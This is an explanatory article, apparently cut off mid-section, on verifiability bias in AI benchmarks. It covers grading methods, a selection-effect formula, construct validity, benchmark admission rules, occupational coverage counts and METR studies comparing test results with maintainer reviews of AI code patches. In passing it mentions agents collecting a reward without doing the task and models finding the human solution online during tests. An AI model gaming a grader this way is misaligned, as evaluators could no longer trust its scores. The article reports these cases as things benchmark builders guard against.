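# Verifiability bias in AI benchmarks and the measurement of model judgement

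## How benchmarks are graded, and what the charge of bias claims

A benchmark has verifiability bias when it over-represents tasks, or parts of tasks, whose success a grader can check easily and objectively. A benchmark is a standardized test for AI models. Developers and researchers run the same tasks on each model, apply the same scoring rule and compare the totals. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats each one as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with a stored answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, which is what people who quote the score usually care about.

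Benchmarks also influence the direction of research. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) dates the deep learning revolution to 2012, when a neural network beat other algorithms at classifying images in the ImageNet benchmark. It also links an earlier collapse of interest and funding to poor results on a speech benchmark that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency ran in 1987.

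Critics charge that benchmarks favour abilities that are easy to test. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, examines a chart from METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task AI models can complete. Lee writes that the chart, like most benchmarks, relies on tasks that are "well-defined, self-contained, and easily verified". In real workplaces, goals change partway through, tasks depend on other tasks and other people, and colleagues may disagree about whether someone did the job well. Lee expects that the abilities researchers can measure may diverge from those they care about. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes a similar point about the bar exam. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of test takers, but the exam emphasises subject knowledge and gives little weight to practical skills, which are much harder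 to test in a standardized format. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2025), in *benchmarks distract us from what matters*, adds that very few people use language models for the sort of mathematics problems found in standard benchmarks.

The same argument arose in school testing decades ago. Frederiksen (1981), in *The Real Test Bias*, observed that multiple-choice tests were so much cheaper that they had "virtually driven out" tests in which pupils construct their own answers. He added that schools under pressure to raise scores then had less reason to teach whatever the cheap tests missed. He also reported that the format made little difference in tests of basic skills but mattered in tests of complex problem solving. Whether a cheap format distorts results therefore depends on the ability being tested.

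Two claims often appear together in this debate, though either can be true without the other. A benchmark might overstate how good models are at open-ended work today, and it might overstate how fast they are improving at it.

### Ways of grading

In an invented task, a Dutch maker of cargo bikes is deciding whether to start selling in Denmark next year. The model receives a folder with a cost sheet, two competitors' price lists, a draft lease for a warehouse in Aarhus, and two consultants' reports that disagree about how fast the market is growing. It has to write the board a two-page memo recommending what to do.

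A benchmark builder who has only an answer key cannot use the memo and has to ask a question whose answer fits in the key. If the cost sheet shows fixed costs of €1.2 million a year and a margin of €400 per bike, the builder can ask how many bikes the company must sell each year to break even and put 3,000 in the key. Or the builder can offer four options (enter now, enter with a local partner, wait a year, stay out) and mark one as correct. A model that guesses at random then gets a quarter of such questions right, and a model with a good case for waiting gets no credit if the marked answer is to enter with a partner. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark for comparing human and model reasoning, raises this objection to multiple choice and cites studies in which models perform much worse on open-ended questions. Some of that drop presumably comes from the loss of lucky guesses, so its size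 alone is weak evidence that the models lack ability.

A programmatic check is grading by code. The simplest kind compares an answer with the key. Software is usually graded with unit tests, small programs that run the submitted code and inspect the result. For the memo, a script could confirm that the file opens, the text is under 1,000 words, the break-even cell in the attached spreadsheet reads 3,000, and both competitors' names appear. The script runs in a second and gives the same result every time, but it would also pass a memo with a bad recommendation.

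A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, and the grader marks the work one criterion at a time. *CL-bench* (2026) tests how well models learn from material in the prompt. Domain experts write its criteria as yes-or-no questions, on average 16.6 per task, and a language model answers them. One criterion is that the response should give the production budget of a Star Wars film as $447 million net or $533 million gross, the figures in the first source. A rubric for the memo might award ten points for the break-even figure, ten for noticing that the two reports disagree, ten for a clear recommendation and five for naming both competitors.

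That brings much more of the memo into the score. But suppose the draft lease forbids retail sales from the warehouse, and the rubric's writer overlooked the clause. If a model builds its whole recommendation around that clause, its memo earns no points for that recommendation, even though it's the best part. Another memo could get all 35 points with a recommendation that doesn't follow from the rest of its text. Rubrics can include criteria for judgement, as those in *CL-bench* do, but these cover only the judgements that the experts who wrote them foresaw.

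In pairwise comparison, the grader reads two memos and picks the better one, so nobody has to foresee what the answers will contain. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, where experts compare the model's document or spreadsheet with one made by a human expert. The resulting win rate depends on what the model's work is compared with, and a memo can win even when neither is fit for the board.

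In a holistic review, a person decides whether a whole piece of work is good enough to use. Here the company's head of strategy reads the memo and says whether she would send it to the board. If she knows the lease, she will notice which memo dealt with it. Reaching a verdict takes an hour of a senior person's time, and her counterpart at another firm might disagree with it. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests borrowing institutions in which people already judge each other's work, such as law reviews and conference prize committees. As a precedent, it cites the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI solutions by the criteria they used for the human contestants.

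A model judge is a language model used as a grader. It can mark a rubric, choose between two memos or give an overall verdict, so the term identifies who did the grading but not what the grader looked at. Model judges are attractive because they cost less than human graders. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) says that turning an existing exam into a benchmark is mostly a solved problem for multiple-choice items but expensive for everything else, because essays and proofs need a grader. With model judges, that money goes to computing instead of people. They also have known biases toward longer answers, answers in certain positions and the output of their own model family. A padded four-page memo might therefore beat a concise two-page one. Researchers test model judges by measuring their agreement with human graders, often with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement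 expected by chance.

Most benchmarks use cheap grading methods such as exact matching, or did until recently. In a sample covering 2018 to 2024, Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of the score and 40.7% used nothing else. Model judges were used in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%, with only 1.8% relying on human ratings alone.

### What counts as judgement

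Judgement here means choosing well when there is no answer key. It includes deciding what is important, whether the evidence suffices, what to leave out, and when to stop or ask. The memo's writer has to see that the lease matters more than the competitors' prices, decide whether two conflicting reports are enough to support any recommendation, cut most of the folder's contents, and perhaps, before writing, ask the board whether the budget is fixed.

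Judgement is different from difficulty. A checkable task, meaning one whose result an answer key or a program can mark right or wrong, may be harder than anything in the folder. Epoch AI's collection FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of mathematics problems that people have tried and failed to solve, chosen so that a program can check a proposed solution. Solving one takes judgement about which approach to try and when to drop it, and checkable benchmarks reward that judgement indirectly, through the result. The charge of bias concerns choices that don't affect a checkable result, such as the choice to put the lease in the first paragraph.

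Open-ended tasks involve many such choices. They have many acceptable results, and competent people must judge the quality of those results and may disagree. These tasks may also have the highest stakes. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) sorts legal tasks into information processing, work that involves creativity, reasoning or judgement, and predictions about the future. It argues that the tasks that would change the profession most are harder to evaluate, which makes them most prone to overoptimism about what AI can do.

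### Three routes to bias

A builder can arrive at a biased benchmark by exclusion, by rewriting or by partial scoring.

Exclusion means that the memo is never included in the benchmark. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing tasks, requires that a program be able to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones and tells builders to reject tasks with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun". There are decent reasons for the rule. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), engineering experts reviewed 30 coding tasks along with an automatic grader's verdicts on two models' solutions. They judged five of the 58 verdicts wrong, and in all five the grader had failed a solution to a task whose description omitted details that the reference solution contained. *Benchmark Factory* proposes a filter that removes or rewrites under-specified tasks. This should make grading fairer, but it could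 also remove tasks in which working out what the client wants is much of the work.

In rewriting, the benchmark builder keeps the subject but changes the task until it has a checkable answer. The memo becomes the break-even question, though the benchmark may still be labelled "business strategy". MedQA is a well-known case in medicine. Each item is a short clinical vignette with a multiple-choice question. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) compares these items with real patient records, which pair a clinical note with the decision that followed.

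Rewriting a task need not make it shallow. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) describes a course in which students turned the standards of their own disciplines into questions for AI research tools. The answers average 29.3 characters, yet a tool can miss them by searching for the wrong thing, trusting the wrong document or overlooking a distinction that specialists draw. Rewriting does tend to remove the freedom to frame the problem. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) makes this point about DeepResearch Bench II, which grades research reports against detailed criteria drawn from experts' survey articles. The criteria test whether a system can find the evidence and establish the connections that the question calls for, but not whether it can restate the question or propose a different basis for evaluating the answer. The paper offers this as a description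 of what the benchmark measures and states that it is not an accusation.

In partial scoring, the model does the whole task, but the grader scores only the checkable part. The model writes the full memo, for example, and is scored on the break-even figure. Hua and colleagues distinguish the work product a task requires from the result a benchmark evaluates, and give an example from OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark built on old US Treasury Bulletins. One question calls for an inflation-adjusted comparison of defence spending in 1940 and 1953. The benchmark's stated aim is to test reasoning grounded in the documents, but the grader checks only the final number, so a model that produced it from memory would get full credit. Partial scoring is probably the hardest of the routes for an outsider to spot, because the prompts alone look like realistic work.

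### The selection effect

Exclusion lends itself to arithmetic. Let *b* be the share of checkable tasks in the benchmark and *r* their share in real work. Let *V* be the model's success rate on checkable tasks and *O* its success rate on open-ended ones. Then:

- benchmark score = *bV* + (1 − *b*)*O*
- success in real work = *rV* + (1 − *r*)*O*
- overstatement = (*b* − *r*)(*V* − *O*)

The last line is the first minus the second. The bias is a product, so it is zero if either factor is zero. A large gap between *V* and *O* causes no bias if the benchmark has the same mix of tasks as the job, and a different mix causes none if the model is equally good at both kinds of task. If a model were better at open-ended work than at checkable work, a benchmark heavy in checkable tasks would understate its ability.

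In an example with invented numbers, checkable tasks make up 90% of the benchmark and 30% of the job. The model succeeds on 80% of checkable tasks (*V* = 0.8) and 40% of open-ended ones (*O* = 0.4). Its benchmark score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76, but its success rate on the job is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52. A new model then raises *V* to 0.95, with two possible values for *O*.

| | *V* | *O* | Benchmark | Real work | Overstatement |
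|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| New model, *O* keeps pace | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| New model, *O* lags | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

If *O* keeps pace with *V*, both totals gain 0.15. The benchmark still overstates the model's performance by 0.24, but it measures the growth correctly. If *O* lags behind *V*, the benchmark total gains 0.14 and the real-work total gains only 0.08, so the benchmark overstates growth too. In general, the benchmark overstates growth by (*b* − *r*) times the difference between the gain in *V* and the gain in *O*.

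In the benchmark column, the new model scores 0.91 in one case and 0.90 in the other, which is too small a difference to show whether real work improved by 0.15 or by about half that. With no open-ended tasks in the benchmark, the two scores would be identical, so evidence about *O* has to come from elsewhere. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) treats it as less clear that the gains from training carry over to harder-to-verify tasks, but entirely possible that little is lost. Scores on different benchmarks do rise together, even across subjects, which is some reason to expect *O* to follow *V*. However, the same article notes that most benchmarking so far has used fairly narrow tasks, so much of that correlation may be among checkable tasks.

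"Growth" here means the change in the share of tasks done well. In percentage terms, however, the benchmark score rises by about 20% and success in real work by about 29% when *O* keeps pace, so the biased benchmark would understate relative progress. Lizka (2026), who disclaims any real background in benchmarking, warns in the forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* against judging progress from the slope of benchmark scores in general, because most have no natural units. The warning seems right, and it applies to critics of benchmarks as much as to enthusiasts.

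The formula accounts only for exclusion. It assumes that checkable tasks in the benchmark are as hard as checkable tasks on the job. Rewriting breaks that assumption, because a vignette with four options is a different task from the clinical decision it replaced. Partial scoring can distort the result even when *b* equals *r*. If a model gets the break-even figure right 95% of the time but writes a usable memo 40% of the time, a benchmark that grades the memo by its figure would record 0.95 when *O* is 0.40. The value of *r* also depends on whether an analyst counts tasks, hours or money.

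### What a score can support

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the construct, the ability or trait the test is named after. Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) explains that the term was the chief innovation of a committee trying to settle what a test's makers should investigate before they publish it. Transformer's *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* illustrates the problem with a sudoku race, which is a poor way to find out which of two people is smarter.

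Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argued that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself. On that view, a benchmark of break-even questions is good evidence of skill at break-even questions. The problem arises when someone interprets the score as skill in business strategy. Messick named two ways such an interpretation can fail. In construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the ability; verifiability bias is mainly a case of this. In construct-irrelevant variance, something unrelated to the ability affects the score. Clues in the answer options can make a test too easy, and an overly strict output format can make it too hard, so a benchmark can also understate a model's ability.

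Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, broke the path from performance to conclusion into separate inferences, each of which needs its own support. Applied to the memo, they run as follows:

- Scoring: the mark reflects the quality of this memo.
- Generalization: the model would do about as well on other tasks of the same kind.
- Extrapolation: success on the test carries over to real market-entry decisions.
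- Decision: the company should therefore let the model write its board memos.

Partial scoring damages the scoring inference, while exclusion and rewriting mostly damage extrapolation.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) reports the objection that so broad a notion of validity covers too many considerations for anyone to say when a test has established it. The part that matters for benchmarks is narrower and hard to dispute. A score supports claims about what the grader checked, and any wider claim needs its own evidence. For example, if someone showed that models with better break-even answers also write better memos, the break-even test, which is easier to grade, would be a reasonable guide to memo writing, even though no grader had read a memo.

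## What benchmark builders select for, and what their benchmarks cover

Some builders publish their rules for accepting and rejecting tasks, and these rules are the most direct evidence that they select for checkability. *Good Benchmarks*, by Ivan Bercovich, grew out of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents (models that can run commands and edit files) solve problems at a computer's command line. Bercovich requires a checking program for every task and wants that program to show no failures even after hundreds of reruns. He also wants tasks that are solvable, completely specified, hard for a good reason, and recognisable to a professional as part of the job.

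The cargo-bike memo would do well on realism, since companies pay people to write such memos. It would fail the rules on specification and on checking programs. As a rough test of specification, Bercovich imagines two experts who read the task and each write a checking program. Any solution that passes one program should pass the other. Two strategy consultants are unlikely to agree that closely about a market-entry memo.

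A builder could try to make the memo usable as a benchmark task. Bercovich writes that if an instruction allows several reasonable approaches, either the checking program must accept all of them or the builder must tighten the instruction. Tightening the instruction is usually simpler, because the programs are harder to write. For the memo, the builder might tell the model to trust the lower growth estimate and to assume that the lease is acceptable. The memo then has a predictable answer, but the builder has already made the decisions that called for judgement.

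These rules leave room for some judgement, because builders should state the goal and let the agent choose the method. In a task about diagnosing a fault, the reference solution has to investigate the system before applying a fix, so an agent must decide where to look and what the evidence means. Bercovich objects to tasks that are hard only because the author withheld a fact. That seems fair to the models, since guessing an unstated convention takes more luck than skill. But facts are often missing on a real job, and a benchmark that never leaves any out can't test whether a model notices that one is missing and asks for it.

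### Admission rules beyond Terminal-Bench

Easy grading is also part of the usual recipe for reasoning benchmarks, as Epoch AI described it in May 2026. The other elements are that the tasks are text-only and that human experts can do them in several hours but models cannot yet do them. Epoch AI considers the recipe obsolete because models have caught up, and gives GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as the typical example. It recommends dropping at least one element.

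A builder can follow Epoch AI's advice and still produce a benchmark made entirely of checkable tasks, because only one of its four options is to accept outputs that are hard to grade. The others are to add images, lengthen the tasks, or pose problems beyond the ability of human experts, and all of these can still be graded against an answer key. In one informal test, Epoch AI's staff photographed the labelled parts of an IKEA kit and asked models in which step of the manual each part first appears. The top models scored around 40%. The test adds the need for vision, but every answer is still either right or wrong.

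FrontierMath: Open Problems uses the last option. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, explains the process on Epoch AI's podcast. Each contributor proposes an unsolved problem and writes a program to verify solutions, and Burnham reviews all the problems. Coming up with ideas is the bottleneck, because a problem must be unsolved, interesting and verifiable at once, a combination that Burnham concedes is somewhat unnatural. Nobody writes up a question whose answer would be a new theory, or a long argument that only a mathematician could assess, so such questions would not appear in a list of rejected submissions.

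The format of MirrorCode, which Epoch AI built with METR, excludes open-ended work. The model must re-create an existing command-line program so that its version produces the same outputs. It gets the documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. The builders can raise the difficulty by choosing larger programs, and in early experiments the best systems rebuilt a program with about 16,000 lines of C in the original. However, the model doesn't have to decide what the software should do. Tom Adamczewski, the benchmark's main engineer, says that it should show whether an AI system can do anything in software engineering if people tell it very precisely what to do. A high score would support that claim, but it wouldn't show that the system can decide what to build. Burnham adds that the more complex programs may require architectural taste to keep the code workable, so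 some judgement may affect the result.

Builders who give up programmatic checks still select which tasks to include. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a benchmark of projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, where human graders mainly judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The median project took a human 11.5 hours. The builders collected 550 projects and kept 240 after filtering for completeness, reproducibility and professional quality. They drew on 23 of Upwork's 64 domains and excluded projects that required physical labour, long-term evaluation or direct interaction with the client.

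Such a benchmark might include the memo with its recommendation intact, and a grader could reward a model for noticing that the lease matters. But the model couldn't ask the board about the budget, and nobody would wait two years to see how the Danish launch went. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews this benchmark together with GDPval and APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from law, consulting and banking, and finds the tasks well-defined and relatively self-contained. With human grading, a benchmark can again cover choices about content and emphasis, but a self-contained task still gives a model little reason to stop and ask questions.

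### Cost and the other reasons

Cost is the usual explanation for why benchmark builders favor automatic scoring. Adamczewski says on Epoch AI's podcast that an algorithm scores basically all traditional benchmarks. He thinks paying people to do it would once have been ludicrous, because benchmarks had around a thousand samples and human time costs too much.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, a researcher tests five models, and an expert paid $100 an hour needs one hour to grade each answer. Grading one attempt at each task by each model takes 2,500 hours and costs $250,000. If each model attempts every task five times, to average out luck, the cost rises to $1.25 million.

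The hourly rate is realistic. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report on people paid to train AI models, gives average pay of $111 an hour at Mercor, which supplies experts to AI laboratories. At that rate, the single round costs $277,500. Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. These rates cover writing problems as well as marking answers, and clients presumably pay more than the experts receive.

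The figure of an hour per answer is less certain. Burnham says that the Remote Labor Index discloses little about what its graders were paid, and he doubts that its makers invested much in grading. Many of the outputs are visual, and many failures are obvious. In one test case, a model asked to draw the Superman logo submitted an unrecognisable blob, which a grader could reject in much less than an hour. Burnham expects finer judgements to be harder, and a plausible memo with a bad recommendation could easily take more than an hour to grade.

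Cheap grading also doesn't make a benchmark cheap to build. According to *Good Benchmarks*, some Terminal-Bench tasks have taken an author and a reviewer well over forty hours of work. At the same invented rate of $100 an hour, forty hours cost $4,000, so a set of 500 such tasks would cost $2 million, as much as eight rounds of the human grading above. This overstates the cost of checking programs, because only some tasks take that long and writing the program is only part of the work. Nearly all of a program's cost comes from writing it, whereas a human grader must be paid for every answer. If the program takes *v* hours to write and a person needs *g* hours to grade an answer, the program is cheaper once the benchmark has graded more than *v*/*g* answers per task. With *v* = 40 and *g* = 1, that happens after eight rounds of five models.

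Because each extra run costs little, anyone with access to a new model from a little-known company can put it through an automatically graded benchmark straight away. Burnham accepts that benchmarks with human judges will lose this advantage, but thinks the loss is worth bearing. He also suggests comparing benchmarking budgets with the revenue of AI companies. On that comparison, $250,000 is a small sum for a large developer, though it would stop most university groups. If cost alone explained the rule against subjective grading, the rule should be weakening wherever there is money. To some extent it is, as OpenAI paid experts to grade GDPval.

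Bercovich defends the rule for its reliability. A Terminal-Bench task must behave the same over time and on any adequate hardware, without relying on live outside services, so that results are comparable. If one head of strategy grades a model's memo in March and another grades a different model's memo in October, part of the difference between the scores may come from the graders. The same requirement excludes work that depends on a live market or on another person's replies.

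Checkable answers also reduce disputes. Bercovich writes that specialist tasks tend to get stuck in a loop where a reviewer calls the task underspecified and the author replies that the convention it relies on is standard in the field. His solution is to require an authoritative source for the convention. People can settle disputes without an answer key, but it takes work. Burnham describes how two judges mark each solution at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They start from extensive rubrics, revise them when unexpected solutions turn up, and argue over the marks. The Olympiad had decades to develop that process, and most professions have nothing like it for grading AI work.

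Another reason is that fluent writing can't sway a program. A unit test gives no credit for a confident explanation of code that doesn't run. *Good Benchmarks* warns that technical, specialised-sounding work can fool non-experts who review proposed tasks, and people who grade a model's answers presumably face the same risk. Programs can also fail as graders, and Bercovich tells builders to look for ways an agent could collect the reward without doing the task. Errors in the tests of SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, show that a program can also give the same wrong verdict every time.

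Cost therefore explains well why human grading was rare when academics built large benchmarks on small budgets. It explains less well why builders who will spend a working week on one task still insist on grading by a program. Their obstacle is the difficulty of agreeing on what counts as correct, which a bigger grading budget won't remove.

### Coverage of occupations

Admission rules show what builders intend, but not what the resulting benchmarks contain. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, to the US labour market. They used O\*NET, a government database of 1,016 occupations and the activities each involves. They sampled the larger benchmarks until new tasks added little variety, which left 10,288 tasks overall. A language model then labelled each task with the kinds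 of work it resembled and the skills it required. In a check on 90 tasks, two human annotators and the model agreed about 90% of the time.

Most of the benchmark tasks fall in the computer and mathematical domain, but 92.4% of US employment lies elsewhere, according to the project's website, *AI Agents for Human Work*. Some of the neglected work is mostly digital. The study rates 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital, yet management makes up 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3%.

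Benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. Two of the 41 skills, getting information and working with computers, receive far more attention than their importance in the labour market would suggest. Interaction with other people, which is part of most jobs, receives very little. Tasks also tend to stay within a few domains, and only 8.5% span more than three.

The headline coverage figures look better, at 56.5% of work domains and 85.4% of skills. All the domain percentages in the study are multiples of 1/23, and O\*NET has 23 job families, so the study appears to count a family as covered if it has at least one matching task. By that standard 13 families are covered, but a family counts even if only a handful of items match it. The shares of examples count a single web-shopping request and a long freelance project equally, which gives too much weight to benchmarks with many small tasks. GDPval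 had the widest coverage of any benchmark in the study but contributed only 220 tasks.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* is a second count that uses a similar method. It compares 29 benchmarks with the 18,797 tasks that O\*NET lists for 923 occupations. A language model matched benchmark prompts to these tasks, and Mercor called a task covered if at least five prompts matched it. Only 924 tasks, about 5%, were covered. They belong to 208 occupations, and six of the 22 job families on the map have no covered occupation. Using another study's estimates of how long workers spend on each task, Mercor concludes that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no benchmark coverage.

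The map shows an occupation as covered if benchmarks cover at least one of its tasks. The average occupation has about 20 tasks, and the average covered occupation has between four and five that are covered. The map shows 29 of 36 computer and mathematical occupations as covered, compared with 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations and 9 of 62 education occupations.

For three largely digital families, the two counts can be set side by side.

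| Job family | Digital share of work, Wang and colleagues | Share of benchmark examples, Wang and colleagues | Occupations covered, Mercor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 21 of 56 |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% | 5 of 7 |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 19 of 56 |

Legal work is almost absent by one measure but among the best-covered job families by the other. Both can be right, because a few dozen prompts can cover most legal occupations on Mercor's map and still be a tiny fraction of all benchmark tasks. The two projects also chose different benchmarks, and Mercor limited how many it took from each job family because popular benchmarks contain so much software engineering and research.

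Mercor's totals are also lower because it left out benchmarks on which frontier models already score near the maximum, and those that test question answering instead of agentic work. A medical question set such as MedQA would not count, so the low figure for healthcare leaves out some existing tests of models on medicine. Mercor calls the results provisional and notes that any incomplete list of benchmarks will make coverage look lower than it is.

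Mercor also has a commercial interest in finding that most work lacks evaluations, because it sells them. Brendan Foody, its co-founder and chief executive, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, partly to expand its evaluation business. The 29 benchmarks also include Mercor's own APEX series. The 90% figure therefore deserves some caution. The broad pattern is easier to trust, since the university researchers who made the other count also found programming heavily over-represented.

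### Why thin coverage is not yet verifiability bias

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to methodological convenience, arguing that researchers favour domains where instructions are easy to write and rewards are easy to verify. This is reasonable, but their data sort tasks by occupation and skill, so the claim about verification is their interpretation. Several other causes would produce much the same pattern.

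Some work is missing from benchmarks because it is physical. An agent that operates a computer can't draw blood or repair a roof, even if the result would be easy to check. This explains part of the gap in healthcare, but little of the gap in management or law.

Privacy may matter more for benchmarks of business judgement. A benchmark of board decisions, for example, needs board papers, which companies rarely publish. Foody writes that the clearest picture of economically valuable work is found inside companies. The Remote Labor Index had to obtain projects from individual freelancers and remove personal information. Burnham suspects that AI companies collect cases from inside businesses for their own evaluations. If so, any count of public benchmarks leaves those evaluations out.

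Builders also write tasks about what they know. According to *Good Benchmarks*, most of the first Terminal-Bench tasks were problems that a contributor had faced at work. The contributors were practising engineers and people with advanced degrees, so they wrote engineering tasks. Hotel managers would presumably have written different tasks, even under the same rule about checking programs.

The benchmarks on Mercor's map cover many of lawyers' tasks but barely any of those of legal secretaries and court clerks, though language models could help with all three jobs to a similar degree. Clerical work has more right and wrong answers than legal advice does, so builders who cared only about easy checking would have started there. Mercor finds that coverage rises with the total wages paid in an occupation. This suggests that money draws builders to some fields where grading is hard, but the evidence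 is weak because Mercor chose the benchmarks partly for economic relevance and APEX-Agents includes corporate law.

A field can be well covered by benchmarks that are still biased toward what is easy to verify. Software is the best-covered field, and its benchmarks mostly use unit tests. They could all fail to grade whether the code is readable or the feature was worth building, and a map of benchmarks by occupation would still show software as covered.

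Neither map measures *b* or *r*, the checkable shares of the benchmark and of real work in the formula for the selection effect. The figures from Bean and colleagues on exact matching come closer to measuring *b*, but they describe how builders graded their tasks and don't show which tasks could not have had an answer key. To estimate *r*, researchers would have to sample real job tasks, have several people label each one as checkable or open-ended, and report how often the labelers agreed.

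O\*NET's tasks for lawyers show where the labelling would be difficult. They include drafting contracts, advising clients on business transactions, supervising assistants and analysing the probable outcomes of cases. A program could confirm that a contract contains the required clauses, but not that it protects the client. Advice and supervision have no answer key. A forecast of a case's outcome can be checked once the court rules, perhaps three years later, so the labellers would need a rule for tasks whose results are objective but arrive too late for any benchmark to use.

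## The same work graded by tests and by people

Researchers can measure how far a score misstates the quality of the work, which coverage counts can't show, by having both tests and people grade the same work. If code passes the tests but the project's maintainer would reject it, neither the model nor the task explains the difference, because both grades are for the same submission.

Software is convenient for such comparisons because tests and human review were both used to grade it long before AI. Someone who fixes a bug in an open-source project submits a patch, a set of changes to the code, as a pull request to the project's public repository. A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, reads the patch and decides whether to merge it into the main version. Most projects also have unit tests that run automatically. SWE-bench uses only the tests, whereas a merge decision is close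 to a holistic review.

### Fifteen submissions from one model

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 describes a small comparison prompted by two results that seemed to conflict. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person an hour. Yet in a randomized trial, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI on their own projects, where many tasks also took about an hour. One possible explanation was that automatic scoring gives credit for work that developers can't use yet.

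METR took 18 tasks from that trial, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from the Python project hypothesis. The maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The model worked alone and couldn't see the tests that the human author had written for the same change. It passed them in 38% of its attempts (95% confidence interval ±19 percentage points). METR excluded a few runs in which the model found the human solution online.

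Staff at METR then picked one attempt per task at random and reviewed the 15 they had time for. None was good enough to merge as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the test results and the reviews differed on four submissions, a smaller disagreement than comparing 38% with zero suggests. If half of all test-passing submissions were mergeable, reviewers would still reject all four about 6% of the time.

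Of those four, one had a fault in its core functionality that the tests missed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and two had other flaws such as verbose code. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work took. METR calls these estimates very rough, and the original authors did not make them.

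One task asked for a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji. The model's version passed the human author's 26 tests and behaved like the human version. But it was longer, counted the characters itself when the project already had a function for that, and lacked proper tests or documentation.

Only some of these faults are failures of judgement. Reusing existing code takes some sense of how the project fits together, but a program can check formatting and whether a patch contains any documentation. Part of the disagreement therefore came from leaving easy automated checks out of the score. Both projects are also large and mature, with very high standards, and a developer writing a small tool for private use might have accepted the same code.

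### Maintainers as graders

Whether a real project merges a patch depends on more than the code, which limits the use of merged AI patches as a source of more data. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics were the dominant influence on whether projects merged them, for both people and AI agents. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 attempted fixes and found that some went unmerged because of workflow or timing.

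A second METR study, from March 2026, avoids this problem by hiding who wrote each patch. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. As OpenAI explained when it released the set in 2024, a patch must pass tests for the issue itself and tests that check whether it has broken anything else.

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches in a study covering 95 issues. The patches came from five models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each patch, a maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, and gave a reason. The maintainers saw the same issue several times with different patches, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

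The automatic checks that maintainers normally rely on couldn't run on old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also told them to ignore missing tests, which were the most common fault among the passing patches in the 2025 study. Missing tests therefore can't explain the rejections in 2026.

Reviewers also reject acceptable work, so METR measured how strict these reviewers were by mixing in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%, which means that they accept the model's patches half as often as the previously merged human patches. All the human patches pass the tests, so the models' test scores need no adjustment.

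The 50% figure overstates the share of patches that deserve merging if maintainers also accept some bad ones. Let *q* be the share of a model's patches that deserve merging, and suppose maintainers accept 68% of those and a share *f* of the rest. Their overall acceptance rate is then 0.68*q* + *f*(1 − *q*), and dividing it by 0.68 gives *q* only if *f* is zero. If *f* is 10%, a raw rate of 34% means that *q* is about 41%, not 50%.

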